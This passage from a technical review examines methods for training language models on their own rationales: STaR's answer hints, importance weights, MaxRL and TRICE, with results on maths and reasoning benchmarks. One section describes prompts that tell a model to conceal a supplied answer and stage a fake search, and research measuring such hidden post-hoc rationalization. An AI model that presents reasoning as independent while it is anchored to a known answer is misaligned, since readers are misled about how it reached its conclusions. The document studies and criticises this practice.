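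The bound follows from the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, which holds for every positive u. Let u be the ratio p_new(z|x)/p_old(z|x), multiply both sides by p_old(z|x) c(z,y), and sum over the rationales. The left side becomes the new accuracy, and the right side becomes the fine-tuning objective plus terms that involve only the old model. Lee and colleagues state the result for any proposal, including a model that has seen the answer.

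In the cake example, if one round doubles the probabilities of A and B, accuracy rises from 0.15 to 0.30, and the bound guarantees 0.15 × (1 + log 2), or about 0.25. If the round instead moves all the probability to A and B in a two-to-one ratio, accuracy rises to 1, but the bound guarantees only 0.43. The bound is exact when the new model matches the old one and becomes looser as the two diverge, which is a reason to generate new rationales after each round.

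This bound is on accuracy, though Lee and colleagues start from EM on the log-likelihood. The update becomes weighted by accuracy when a single filtered attempt replaces a posterior sample, because a failed attempt gives no update, whereas an exact sampler would try again. For the cake question, the average filtered update is 0.10 ∇ log p(A|x) + 0.05 ∇ log p(B|x), which is the posterior average multiplied by 0.15.

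### Whether removing the weight helps on hard questions

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer log p, or any other rescaling, to plain accuracy. For a single question, all increasing functions of p reach their maximum at the same point. For many questions, a sufficiently flexible model maximizes any of them by answering every question correctly. They compare this choice to choosing between two standard loss functions in classification, where the better loss varies by task. They also note that the sum of log p is not a true maximum-likelihood objective when a question has several correct answers.

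Their argument is about where training would end if it reached a perfect optimum. They accept that the choice may affect how training gets there. Real training has a limited budget, and the model must share its weights among questions. Accuracy weighting could matter a great deal under those conditions, so experiments are needed to test whether it does.

Tajwar and colleagues tested a method called MaxRL, which divides the summed gradient of the correct attempts by the number of correct attempts instead of the number of all attempts. This is the per-question averaging that Davis and Recht analysed. They motivate it with the series

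log p = −(1−p) − (1−p)²/2 − (1−p)³/3 − …

in which (1−p)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail. Expected reward keeps only the first term. Each additional attempt per question adds another term to the objective that MaxRL follows, so more sampling changes the objective itself as well as reducing noise.

In image classification, where exact maximum likelihood is the standard training method, MaxRL closely matched it when given enough samples. A basic expected-reward method made almost no progress from a low starting accuracy. In a second experiment, a small network of about 3 million parameters was trained to navigate a million different mazes. RLOO, a standard expected-reward method, did worse with 128 attempts per maze than MaxRL did with 4, and GRPO with 128 attempts did worse than MaxRL with 16.

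The GSM8K experiment used a language model with 360 million parameters, trained for up to 50 passes through the data. RLOO and GRPO reached their best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL improved more slowly, but it overtook them at around 30 passes and reached a higher peak. RLOO and GRPO also lost much of the model's original ability to solve a problem at least once in many attempts (measured by pass@k, where k is the number of attempts), while MaxRL lost much less.

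The largest experiments used Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and about 50,000 maths problems. Tajwar and colleagues compared MaxRL with GRPO on four test sets, including problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult high-school competition. MaxRL's single-attempt accuracy was similar to GRPO's or better. Its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the base model's in seven of the eight combinations of model and test set. When a perfect checker picked out correct solutions, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same success rate.

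The most direct evidence about hard questions is that MaxRL solved a larger share of its training problems at least once than GRPO did, throughout training on both GSM8K and the larger maths dataset. GRPO and RLOO tended to push each problem's accuracy towards either 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept a broad spread. One would expect this if accuracy weighting stops a model from improving on problems it rarely solves.

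These results come from MaxRL's developers, and the Qwen3 runs removed only part of the weighting. With 16 attempts per problem, the practical version of MaxRL uses the first 15 terms of the series, one fewer than the number of attempts. A problem with accuracy 0.01 then has about one seventh of the weight of a problem with accuracy 0.9. The gains also appeared mainly in pass@k, which the additional terms directly reward. The case for changing the objective is weaker for someone who needs a good answer from a single attempt.

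Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, argues on theoretical grounds that the log-likelihood weighting is a useful reference point but not always the best choice. Zheng considers a family of objectives that weight ∇p by p^−γ, where γ = 0 gives expected reward, γ = 1 gives log-likelihood, and larger values favour hard questions even more. The best γ depends on the measure of success, how easily training can change the accuracy on each question, and noise. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, expected reward scales the update from that rationale by 1/16, while log-likelihood uses it at full size. Log-likelihood therefore makes the updates from hard questions larger but less reliable. If the one success was a lucky guess, its faulty reasoning has 16 times as much effect as it would under expected reward.

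Zheng also warns that changing the weights changes the overall size of the updates. At a fixed learning rate, an objective may look better only because its updates are larger. Researchers comparing MaxRL with other methods need to rule this out before attributing an improvement to the balance between easy and hard questions.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) considers rewards based on the probability that the model assigns to a reference answer after writing a rationale. If that probability starts near zero, using it directly as the reward produces no learning, while its logarithm can still distinguish a very small probability from an even smaller one. Maximizing this logarithmic reward differs from maximizing log p(y|x), because it averages the logarithm over rationales instead of taking the logarithm of the average probability. The logarithmic reward also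 can't use a 0-or-1 check, since the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) extend MaxRL to rewards between 0 and 1. Their objective averages the log-probability of exceeding a reward threshold over all thresholds, and it reduces to MaxRL when the only rewards are 0 and 1. They report that a model trained with this objective learned to navigate mazes from a starting success rate of 0.01%, where expected-reward methods failed. Several of them also worked on MaxRL, so this is not an independent test, and the maze results may not hold for written reasoning.

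No choice of weights helps with a question that the model never solves, because sampling produces no correct rationale to train on. Davis and Recht make the same point about the whole family of methods. Rationales for these questions have to come from a source other than the model's unaided attempts.

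## Rationalization as a biased proposal

When the model fails a question, STaR adds the correct answer to the prompt and has the same model generate a rationale. The hinted model has its own distribution over rationales, q(z|x,y). This distribution differs from the prior because the prompt is different, and from the posterior because the posterior keeps correct rationales in the same proportions as the model would write them without the hint.

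### Two ways to condition on an answer

Conditioning on the answer with Bayes' rule only filters and rescales the model's distribution over unaided rationales. Putting the answer in the prompt instead samples whatever the model tends to write after that text, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the two distributions match. For example, a model rarely opens an unaided solution to a hard problem by stating the correct answer, because it hasn't worked it out yet, but it can easily do so when the answer is in the prompt.

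Zelikman and colleagues write the hinted distribution as p(r|x,y), where r is the rationale. This is also the usual notation for the posterior, so it can hide the difference between the two distributions. *In-Token Rationality Optimization* (2025), which trains a model token by token towards its own hinted predictions, estimates the posterior by adding the answer to the input.

In the cake example, suppose the hint "4" changes the weak model's probabilities to 0.20 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.10 for C. B might gain the most because adding 2 and 2 is an easy way to reach 4 when the answer is already given. The filter removes C, so B makes up 0.70/0.90 = 7/9 of the surviving rationales, compared with 1/3 of the posterior.

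STaR uses the hint only after an unaided attempt has failed, which reduces the bias a little. If both attempts are random samples, A enters the training data with probability 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.27 and B with probability 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.70 = 0.645, so B's share is 0.645/0.915, or about 70%. The original STaR decodes greedily, and if greedy decoding returns the most probable rationale, the unaided attempt always gives C and the hinted attempt always gives B.

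| | A (sound) | B (unsound) | C (wrong answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Posterior | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Hinted proposal | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Hinted proposal after the filter | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Two-stage STaR with random sampling | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Importance weight for hinted samples | 0.5 | 0.071 | 0 |
| Hinted proposal after filter and weights | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

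The two-stage mixture moves towards the posterior as the model gets better at answering a question. If the prior were 0.40 on A and 0.20 on B, with the same hinted proposal, B's share of the training data would fall to 50%. The bias is therefore largest on the questions the model usually fails, where it needs the hint.

### The weight that STaR leaves out

Importance weighting would correct the proportions. In the example, the weight c(z,y) p(z|x) / q(z|x,y) is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5 for A and 0.05/0.70, about 0.071, for B. These weights restore the posterior's shares of 2/3 and 1/3. The program can compute both probabilities in the ratio from the model's token probabilities by running the model over the same rationale twice, once with the hint in the prompt and once without.

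Zelikman and colleagues suggest that rationalization could be seen as an off-policy estimate of their objective, with the hinted model as the proposal. The estimate is off-policy because the samples come from a different distribution than the one being trained. Such an estimate normally includes an importance weight to correct for this difference, but STaR omits it and trains on hinted and unhinted rationales equally.

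The weight also appears, as the ratio p_new/q, in Lee, Kveton and colleagues' proof of the lower bound on accuracy. It disappears when they replace the ratio with 1 plus its logarithm.

The bound still holds for a hinted proposal, but it is much less informative. In the cake example, the current model's accuracy is 0.15, and the bound guarantees only that it is at least −1.09, which is true of any accuracy. Training could raise the bound a long way before the bound guaranteed any improvement. The bound reaches its maximum, about 0.995, when the new model puts 2/9 on A and 7/9 on B. A new model with the posterior's proportions would also have an accuracy of 1, but the bound would guarantee only 0.62. Maximizing the bound therefore favours the hinted model's mixture of reasoning over the posterior's.

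These numbers are illustrative, and a good hint could favour sound reasoning instead. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that knowing the answer may help a model judge whether each step makes the conclusion more likely. If the hint gave 0.70 to A and 0.20 to B, A would make up 7/9 of the filtered data, compared with 2/3 under the posterior. Importance weights would then make the data worse by restoring the 2/3 share, because they match the data to the model's unaided reasoning, which may itself be poor.

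A practical reason to leave the weights out is that they make the update noisy. Suppose the hint raises the log-probability of one 200-token rationale by 0.05 per token more than it raises another's. Their weights then differ by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, so one rationale supplies nearly the whole update.

*Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (2026) keeps the weight for a model that reasons about a situation before choosing an action. A rationale gets a high weight if it makes the expert's action probable and the model could plausibly have written it without knowing that action. The paper also uses the weights to measure whether a reasoning strategy is useful. It compares rationales with and without the strategy, and relates the average log-ratio of their weights to how much closer the strategy brings the model's actions to the expert's.

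### What the bias buys

The hint provides training data on questions that the model almost never solves. If the model solves a question once in a thousand attempts without the hint, and nine in ten hinted attempts pass the filter, the hint reduces the average number of attempts per correct rationale from about a thousand to slightly more than one.

Adding the plain weights would cancel much of this advantage. Their average is p(y|x), the model's unaided accuracy, which is 0.15 in the cake example and 0.001 for the harder question. For the harder question, the corrected update would be as small, on average, as the update from unaided sampling, because both follow the gradient of expected reward.

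Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights for the same question avoids the problem. Every question with a correct hinted rationale then counts equally, as under the log-likelihood objective. However, the corrected proportions are only approximate, and a single rationale gets no correction because its weight divided by itself is 1. STaR keeps at most one hinted rationale per question, so normalizing the weights this way would leave its data unchanged. With two correct hinted rationales per cake question, B's average share of the total weight falls from 78% to 65%. With ten, it falls to about 40%, still above the posterior's 33%. The correction therefore requires several hinted attempts per question, which takes more computation than STaR's single attempt but far less than a thousand unaided ones.

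### Giving the hint on every question

Lee, Kveton and colleagues tested how much the choice of proposal matters by comparing three samplers within the same training loop. The first makes a single unaided attempt per question, the second is STaR, and the third, prompt posterior sampling (PPS), skips the unaided attempt and gives the hint every time. All three use the answer filter, and none uses importance weights.

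Despite its name, PPS doesn't sample from the posterior. It is further from the posterior than STaR is, putting 78% on B in the cake example compared with STaR's 70%. Lee, Kveton and colleagues ask only that a proposal yield many correct answers and good rationales.

In the February 2026 version of the paper, five Llama and Qwen models learned to predict scores that people gave to texts. HelpSteer2 contains chatbot responses scored from 0 to 4 on five qualities, and Summarize from Feedback contains summaries scored from 1 to 7 on four qualities. PPS had the highest accuracy in 22 of 25 comparisons on HelpSteer2 and 15 of 20 on Summarize from Feedback. The results for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters also include a version of rejection sampling with up to five attempts.

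| Accuracy on HelpSteer2 (%) | Untrained | One unaided attempt | Up to five unaided attempts | STaR | PPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 30.4 | 30.0 | 34.3 | 36.9 | 37.7 |
| Correctness | 28.3 | 26.6 | 27.9 | 40.5 | 43.9 |
| Coherence | 36.8 | 34.3 | 37.6 | 62.7 | 67.6 |
| Complexity | 15.9 | 22.7 | 40.4 | 51.0 | 51.6 |
| Verbosity | 23.1 | 42.8 | 58.4 | 59.0 | 59.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from using hints at all. STaR scores 7 to 28 points higher than one unaided attempt, while PPS scores less than 5 points higher than STaR on every quality and only 0.05 higher on verbosity. The untrained model's helpfulness score varies by almost 0.4 points between the paper's tables, so the smallest gaps mean little. PPS's advantage also depends on the amount of data. With 1,000 training examples instead of 2,000, STaR does better than PPS on three of the five qualities, whereas PPS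 does better on four with 4,000 examples.

The counts of 22 and 15 make the evidence look stronger than it is. The comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same datasets and related models. Each figure is also the highest test accuracy across the training rounds, which overstates the accuracy of a model chosen without looking at the test set.

It is also unclear what the models learned. The hinted model is given a score and writes a rationale to fit it, and the study measures whether the trained model predicts scores correctly, not whether its rationales are sound. The untrained model's 15.9% accuracy on complexity is below the 20% expected from guessing evenly among five scores, so some of the later improvement could come from learning which scores the raters tend to use rather than from reasoning better about the text.

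The first version of the paper, from December 2025, used questions with more objective answers. Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion parameters trained on three multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC and OpenBookQA, which test science knowledge, and MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. PPS again reached the highest accuracy, although STaR had more training data because it keeps the successes from both kinds of attempt. One question was about how a broken bone heals. Before training, the model went through the options one at a time and chose "adaptation". After training with PPS, it explained that repair requires new cells and chose "cell division".

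In both versions, a model given a hint can write a plausible rationale without a long derivation. A correct option or score can be justified in many different ways, whereas a maths answer usually depends on a particular chain of calculations. Lee, Kveton and colleagues expect PPS to bring little benefit in complex mathematics.

### When hints make the training data worse

A separate group, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), tested hints on mathematics in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* and found that they did substantial harm. They used Qwen3-8B, a model that already writes long rationales, to generate two sets of solutions to the same 935 maths problems. The model saw only the problem for one set, while for the other it also saw the correct answer and an instruction to write reasoning that arrives at it. Every solution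 in both sets passed the answer filter. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on each set.

The copy trained on unhinted solutions scored 95.1% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, almost the same as the 95.2% before training. The copy trained on hinted solutions scored 78.9%. On 60 harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the unhinted copy scored 71.7% and the hinted copy scored 44.4%. The two copies did not differ on the easiest level of MATH-500. Hinted solutions were usually shorter, but length did not explain the loss, since a model trained on unhinted solutions cut to the same lengths still scored 95.0%.

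The instruction mattered much more than the presence of the answer.

| Training solutions for Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No answer in the prompt | 95.1 |
| Answer shown, instruction to reason towards it | 78.9 |
| Answer shown, instruction to derive first and state it at the end | 90.7 |
| Answer shown, two more neutral instructions | 93.7 and 94.3 |

Lee, Kveton and colleagues also compared wordings but got a different result. In their main hint, they told the model to explain and justify the given answer. Hints that only gave the correct score led to worse results for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but slightly better ones for complexity. Asking for a justification seems to help in some tasks that mostly consist of justifying an answer, and to hurt when the model has to calculate the answer. But the two studies also differ in their models, the length of the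 rationales and how well the models could do the task beforehand, so they don't show that the type of task caused the different results.

Lee, Lee and colleagues traced most of the harm to solutions that state the answer early. The correct answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47% of hinted solutions, compared with 27% of unhinted ones. A model trained only on the early-answer hinted solutions scored 64.2%, and one trained on the remaining hinted solutions scored 86.2%. Models trained on unhinted solutions to the same two groups of problems scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so the difference did not come from the problems.

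They then deleted the line in each early-answer solution where the answer first appears, which made up about 1.4% of a typical solution. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 88.8%, so that line had caused most of the loss in accuracy.

This result fits the importance weight well. On a hard problem, the model would seldom state the correct answer near the start without a hint, but it does so easily with one. A solution that states the answer early has a low p(z|x) relative to its q(z|x,y), so its weight would be small. STaR weights it the same as any other correct rationale. Lee, Lee and colleagues did not train with importance weights, so it is untested whether weighting would prevent the loss.

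At test time, models trained on hinted solutions stated an answer early in their reasoning more often than models trained without hints, even though they had no answer to copy. They also wrote longer solutions and ran out of space more often. On MATH-500, 7.4% of the hinted model's attempts ended without a usable answer, compared with 0.4% for the unhinted model.

The loss ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points across eight models. It was larger for models whose hinted solutions had a greater rise in early answers, with a correlation of 0.96. Six of the eight results come from single training runs, so the correlation is less certain than it looks. In the same comparison on programming problems, with a reference solution as the hint, the loss was 9.5 points on one benchmark and 9.2 on another, even though every training solution passed its tests.

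The main comparison uses only problems that the model solved both with and without the hint, so it leaves out the benefit that rationalization is meant to provide. A further experiment followed STaR more closely by keeping the unhinted solutions and adding hinted ones only for problems that the model had failed. For Qwen3-8B, this lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 95.2% to 91.2%. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which scored 79.6% before training, accuracy was 92.2% without the added solutions and 90.7% with them.

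In the Qwen3-8B run, hinted solutions made up 46% of the training set. If the harm grew in proportion to their share, the loss would be about 7 points, but it was 4. Lee, Lee and colleagues suggest that the newly covered problems offset part of the damage. Both models were already strong on this benchmark, though, and the experiment covers only one round of training. GPT-J in 2022 had far more to learn from new problems, and rationalization improved its results on CommonsenseQA.

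The maths-trained models showed no clear loss on two multiple-choice benchmarks, which Lee, Lee and colleagues take as evidence that the harm is limited to tasks that require a derivation. However, the hinted training data was still mathematics, so the result shows only that the harm did not spread to multiple-choice questions. The experiments with PPS test more directly whether hinted rationales for such questions are safe to train on.

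### Telling the model to hide the hint

A common precaution is to tell the model not to mention the hint. *SkillFactory* (2025) gives Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hints on questions that are too hard for it, warns that it will be penalized for mentioning a hint, and discards any response that contains the word "hint". The prompt also suggests that the model write that something "does not feel right" and then try again, while moving towards the supplied answer. The resulting text may look like a search for the answer even though the model had it from the start.

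In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such instructions reduce the answer's influence or only hide it. They paired each of 10,000 requests from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, with a finished response, then had Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 write reasoning to connect the two. The "answer" here is the entire response rather than a single number or option.

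One of their measures is the overlap in distinctive words between the reasoning and the response. Another, trajectory anchoring, compares the model's uncertainty about each next token with and without the response in view:

(1/T) Σ_t [H(next token | question, reasoning so far) − H(next token | question, response, reasoning so far)]

H is entropy, which is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when only one is. T is the number of tokens in the reasoning. A high score means seeing the response makes the model much more certain of what to write next. Like the importance weight, the measure compares the same model with and without the answer, but it uses the model's uncertainty over all possible next tokens instead of the probability of the token it wrote.

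Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end reduced the word overlap but increased trajectory anchoring. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who try not to think of something and have to keep it in mind to avoid it. This is a hypothesis about the cause that the entropy measurements don't test directly. Filtering a training set for words such as "hint" can therefore remove the visible signs of the answer while the reasoning depends on it more than before.

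Their alternative has the model write a plan, then write the full reasoning from it. Each step of the plan has a label, such as "inference" or "backtrack", and a short description that leaves out specific values, such as "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The method reduced word overlap, trajectory anchoring and the extent to which the reasoning makes the response easier to predict. Models trained on data from a fine-tuned version of the method scored up to 10 points higher than models trained with the instruction to hide the answer. The response remains in the prompt at both stages, so the plan changes the hinted proposal but doesn't correct it to the posterior.

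## Sampling rationales with a Markov chain

Rejection sampling draws rationales from the posterior but is slow on hard questions. Using hints is faster but biases the samples. TRICE (Tuning Rationales with Independence-Chain Expectation-maximization), a training method that Phan and colleagues based on the latent-variable account, spreads the attempts over the whole training run. Each time a question comes up, the model makes one attempt without a hint. If the attempt fails, the program trains on the last correct rationale for that question.

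### One training step

Before training, the program generates and stores one rationale per question, usually with the answer in the prompt. Each training step then has four parts:

1. The program picks a batch of questions and looks up their stored rationales.
2. The current model writes one new rationale per question at temperature 1, without seeing the answer.
3. A new rationale that ends in the correct answer replaces the stored one. Otherwise the stored one stays.
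4. The program averages ∇ log p(z|x) over the stored rationales that are correct and moves the weights a small step in that direction.

A question whose stored rationale is wrong contributes nothing to training until the model samples a correct one. After that, the stored rationale is always correct, because only another correct rationale can replace it, and the question counts as much as any other in the batch. Maximizing expected reward would instead weight each question by the model's accuracy on it.

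### Deriving the acceptance rule

A Markov chain is a sequence of random states in which each state depends only on the one before. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) builds a chain whose states follow a chosen distribution in the long run. In TRICE, the states are the successive stored rationales for one question, and the chosen distribution is the posterior.

The Metropolis-Hastings method builds such a chain from any proposal distribution r. If the chain is at z and r proposes z̃, the chain moves to z̃ with probability

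α = min{1, [p(z̃|x,y) / r(z̃)] / [p(z|x,y) / r(z)]}

With this choice, a chain that already follows the posterior moves from z to z̃ exactly as often as it moves back, so its distribution stays the same.

By Bayes' rule, the posterior is p(z|x) p(y|x,z) / p(y|x). The sum p(y|x), which nobody can compute, appears in both halves of the ratio and cancels. TRICE takes its proposals from the model's unaided attempts, so r(z) = p(z|x) and the prior cancels too:

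α = min{1, p(y|x,z̃) / p(y|x,z)}

With a 0-or-1 check, this ratio is 1 if both rationales are correct and 0 if only the stored one is. If only the new one is correct, the ratio is infinite and the chain accepts it. If both are wrong, the ratio is undefined and the chain keeps the stored one, which makes no difference because neither is used for training. The chain therefore accepts a new rationale exactly when its answer is correct.

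The cake example confirms that the rule preserves the posterior. Suppose the stored rationale is A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. A new attempt gives A with probability 0.10 and B with probability 0.05, and the stored rationale stays with probability 0.85. The probability of A afterwards is 0.10 + 0.85 × 2/3, which is 2/3 again.

Phan and colleagues also describe a version for tasks without a single right answer, such as writing an outline and then a summary. In this version, the chain always accepts a new outline that makes the reference summary more probable, and sometimes accepts one that makes it less probable. If the new outline halves the probability, the chain accepts it half the time.

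The same formula would allow hinted proposals, but acceptance would then depend on the importance weights again. In the cake example, the weights for hinted samples were 0.5 for A and 0.071 for B, so a chain at A would accept a hinted B one time in seven. With long rationales these weights vary enormously, and the chain could get stuck for a long time at a rationale with an unusually high weight. Unaided proposals avoid this problem, but they rarely succeed on hard questions.

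### Hard questions and stale rationales

A stored rationale changes once every 1/p(y|x) visits on average. In the GSM8K experiment, 5,000 steps with 128 questions each came to about 86 visits per training question. If p(y|x), the model's accuracy on a question, stayed at 0.5, the stored rationale would change on about half of the visits. The starting rationale would have a 42% chance of never being replaced if the accuracy stayed at 0.01, and a 92% chance at 0.001.

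A hinted starting rationale therefore lasts longest on the hardest questions. Once an unaided attempt succeeds, the hint no longer directly influences the stored text, because the new rationale is drawn from the model's posterior regardless of which rationale it replaces. If the cake chain starts from a hinted rationale that passed the filter, that rationale is B with probability 78%. With fixed weights, the probability of B falls to 42% after ten visits and 35% after twenty, close to the posterior's 33%.

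On GSM8K, Phan and colleagues found that starting from hinted rationales slowed convergence and worsened results, so they started from unhinted ones. They suspected that a model shown the answer sometimes writes untrustworthy explanations. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025) report a similar problem in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*. In their preliminary experiments, hinted models often reasoned wrongly but still gave the correct answer.

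Slow replacement also biases the update towards reasoning that suited an earlier version of the model, because the weights keep changing. Suppose the chain stored B when the posterior gave it 1/3, and training on other questions has since cut B's prior probability from 0.05 to 0.005. The posterior now gives B less than 5%, but the next correct attempt is about ten visits away on average, and until then every visit pushes B's probability back up.

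This bias is small when the chain changes quickly compared with the weights, which requires either high accuracy or small updates. Phan and colleagues expected the bias to shrink during training, as accuracy rose and the learning rate fell. They reduced the learning rate tenfold in their BIG-Bench Hard runs but kept it constant on GSM8K, where the bias could shrink only through rising accuracy and smaller gradients.

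### Learning from incorrect rationales

The basic update is noisy even for a model that makes no mistakes. Suppose the model writes rationale A two thirds of the time and rationale B the rest. Its accuracy is already at its maximum of 1, so the true gradient is zero. Each step still makes the latest rationale more probable, and these changes cancel out only over many steps.

Phan and colleagues reduce the noise with a control variate, a random quantity that averages zero and that one can subtract without changing the average of an estimate. The gradient of a new attempt has this property if correct and incorrect attempts both count. Probabilities always sum to 1, so

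Σ_z p(z|x) ∇ log p(z|x) = ∇ Σ_z p(z|x) = 0

TRICE subtracts β times this gradient, where β is a number between 0 and 1. The update for a question then depends on whether the new attempt z̃ succeeded:

- If z̃ is correct, the update is (1 − β) ∇ log p(z̃|x).
- If z̃ is wrong and the stored rationale z is correct, the update is ∇ log p(z|x) − β ∇ log p(z̃|x).

After a failure, the model learns to make the stored rationale more probable and the failed one less probable. Setting β to the model's accuracy p is close to optimal when p is high, and the variance is then roughly proportional to 1 − p. Most attempts then succeed, and their updates are multiplied by 1 − p. The updates after failures are still large but rare.

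A simple model of the cake question shows the size of the effect. Each rationale has its own adjustable score, the scores determine their probabilities, and A stays twice as probable as B as accuracy rises. The table gives the variance of the update to A's score, assuming the stored rationale follows the posterior.

| Accuracy | Variance, basic update | Variance with control variate | Share of average update from failed attempts |
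|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.222 | 0.214 | 2% |
| 0.90 | 0.222 | 0.057 | 81% |
| 0.99 | 0.222 | 0.007 | 98% |

The last column is p². Nearly all the learning comes from raising the probability of correct rationales when accuracy is low, and from lowering the probability of wrong ones when accuracy is high. The control variate doesn't change the average update.

When accuracy is low, a model can learn little from its failures, because there are many ways to be wrong and avoiding one of them barely helps it find a right answer. Phan and colleagues show that an estimate based on failures alone would have a variance of about 1/p² times that of the failed attempts' gradients, or 10,000 times at an accuracy p of 0.01. A β close to 0 avoids this noise by giving failures little weight.

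In practice, the program estimates β for each question from the success rate on the other questions in the batch, so that β doesn't depend on the attempt it multiplies. A hard question in an easy batch gets a β that is too high, which adds noise but no bias. Keeping a separate running average for each question did not improve the results.

Failed attempts also add computation because each needs its own gradient. TRICE can limit this by computing only a random subset of the gradients, favouring those with large coefficients and rescaling the total so that it stays correct on average.

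### Results on BIG-Bench Hard

Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on PaLM 2-M, a medium-size Google model. They used prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only a short sequence of vectors placed before the question. These vectors started as the encoding of a few worked examples. In the "bootstrapped" version, the model wrote the examples' rationales before tuning, and the program kept some that reached correct answers, so no human rationales were needed.

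BIG-Bench Hard has 27 tasks, such as logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects. Most had 150 training and 100 test questions. The team trained a separate prompt for each task. Self-consistency used 40 samples per question.

| Method on BIG-Bench Hard | Starting examples | Greedy accuracy (%) | Self-consistency (%) | Training questions with a correct rationale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | bootstrapped | 62.0 | 62.1 | 91.6 |
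| Rejection sampling, four attempts | bootstrapped | 64.6 | 65.3 | – |
| TRICE, basic update | bootstrapped | 67.8 | 68.0 | 98.7 |
| TRICE with control variate | bootstrapped | 72.8 | 73.1 | 98.8 |
| Direct answers, no rationale | questions and answers | 70.4 | – | – |
| TRICE, basic update | human rationales | 73.4 | 75.2 | 98.2 |
| TRICE with control variate | human rationales | 76.7 | 77.6 | 98.6 |

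With bootstrapped examples, TRICE with the control variate beat STaR by 10.8 points on average and did better on 24 of the 27 tasks. It beat direct answering by only 2.4 points, and without the control variate, TRICE scored below direct answering.

The control variate added 5.0 points to bootstrapped TRICE's average accuracy, but the gain was uneven. On one task, web of lies, accuracy rose from 51% to 99%. Across the other 26 tasks, the average gain was 3.3 points.

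TRICE's design partly explains the high share of questions with a correct rationale. TRICE makes about 107 attempts at each question in a typical task and replaces a correct rationale only with another correct one. On these tasks, it also starts with hinted rationales. STaR makes at most two attempts per round and keeps no rationales from earlier rounds.

Bootstrapped TRICE had a correct rationale for an average of 98.8% of the training questions across 27 tasks, but this did not guarantee that the model learned each task. In multistep arithmetic, TRICE scored 2% on the test questions when bootstrapped and 59% when it started from human rationales. The 98.8% average implies that at least about two thirds of the training questions in this task had a correct rationale.

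### GSM8K and the rejection-sampling result

| Method on GSM8K | Greedy accuracy (%) | Self-consistency (%) | Training questions with a correct rationale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, no rationale | 19.4 | – | – |
| STaR | 53.5 | 60.1 | 80.2 |
| Training on human rationales | 58.6 | 73.8 | – |
| TRICE, basic update | 72.8 | 81.5 | 98.9 |
| TRICE with control variate | 74.7 | 82.3 | 98.8 |
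| TRICE with control variate, not bootstrapped | 77.7 | 86.6 | 98.4 |
| Rejection sampling, four attempts | 77.9 | 87.0 | – |

TRICE did far better than STaR on GSM8K, and better than training on the dataset's human rationales. Phan and colleagues suggest that training on human text may do more to match its style than its substance, because an argument's wording takes far more information to specify than the argument itself. The human-rationale runs also overfitted badly, so the team stopped them after 1,000 steps.

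Rejection sampling has the best scores, even though the paper's discussion says that TRICE outperformed it on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard. The preprint and the conference version contain the same numbers and claim. The abstract lists only STaR and prompt tuning as methods that TRICE typically beat.

Different starting examples might explain part of the gap, but the paper doesn't specify which kind rejection sampling used on GSM8K. Only one TRICE row is labeled "not bootstrapped", which suggests that rejection sampling was bootstrapped like the rest. If so, it beat the comparable TRICE run by 3.2 points with greedy decoding and 4.7 with self-consistency. If it started from human examples, the right comparison is with 77.7%, and the difference is about three test problems. TRICE did not outperform rejection sampling on final accuracy in either case.

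The paper makes a better case that TRICE learns faster. With compute per step matched, TRICE reached high training accuracy much sooner than rejection sampling, which made four attempts per question and so used batches a quarter of the size. However, rejection sampling also ran at a tenth of TRICE's learning rate on GSM8K, because its training became unstable at the higher rate. The lower rate may account for some of its slower progress, and the paper reports no TRICE run at that rate.

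The two benchmarks thus favour different methods. A stored rationale should help most when all four attempts at a question often fail, and it matters less when the model already solves many of the questions. The experiments don't isolate this factor, though, and the two sets of runs also differed in the amount of training data and the version of PaLM 2-M.

### Memorized rationales

Phan and colleagues attribute much of STaR's weakness to memorization. If the model learns to reproduce one round's rationales almost exactly, greedy decoding will produce the same ones in the next round, and the model will train on them again. Questions that had no correct rationale before will probably still have none. TRICE may overfit to a small set of questions, but it draws new rationales at every step, so it is less likely to settle on one rationale for each question.

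Their evidence is the training loss at the end of STaR's last round, measured as the negative log-probability of a whole rationale. The loss was below 0.06 on all 27 tasks, so the typical probability of an entire rationale was above 94%. On 19 of those tasks the loss was below 0.01, which puts that probability above 99%. Even random sampling would therefore nearly always return the memorized text.

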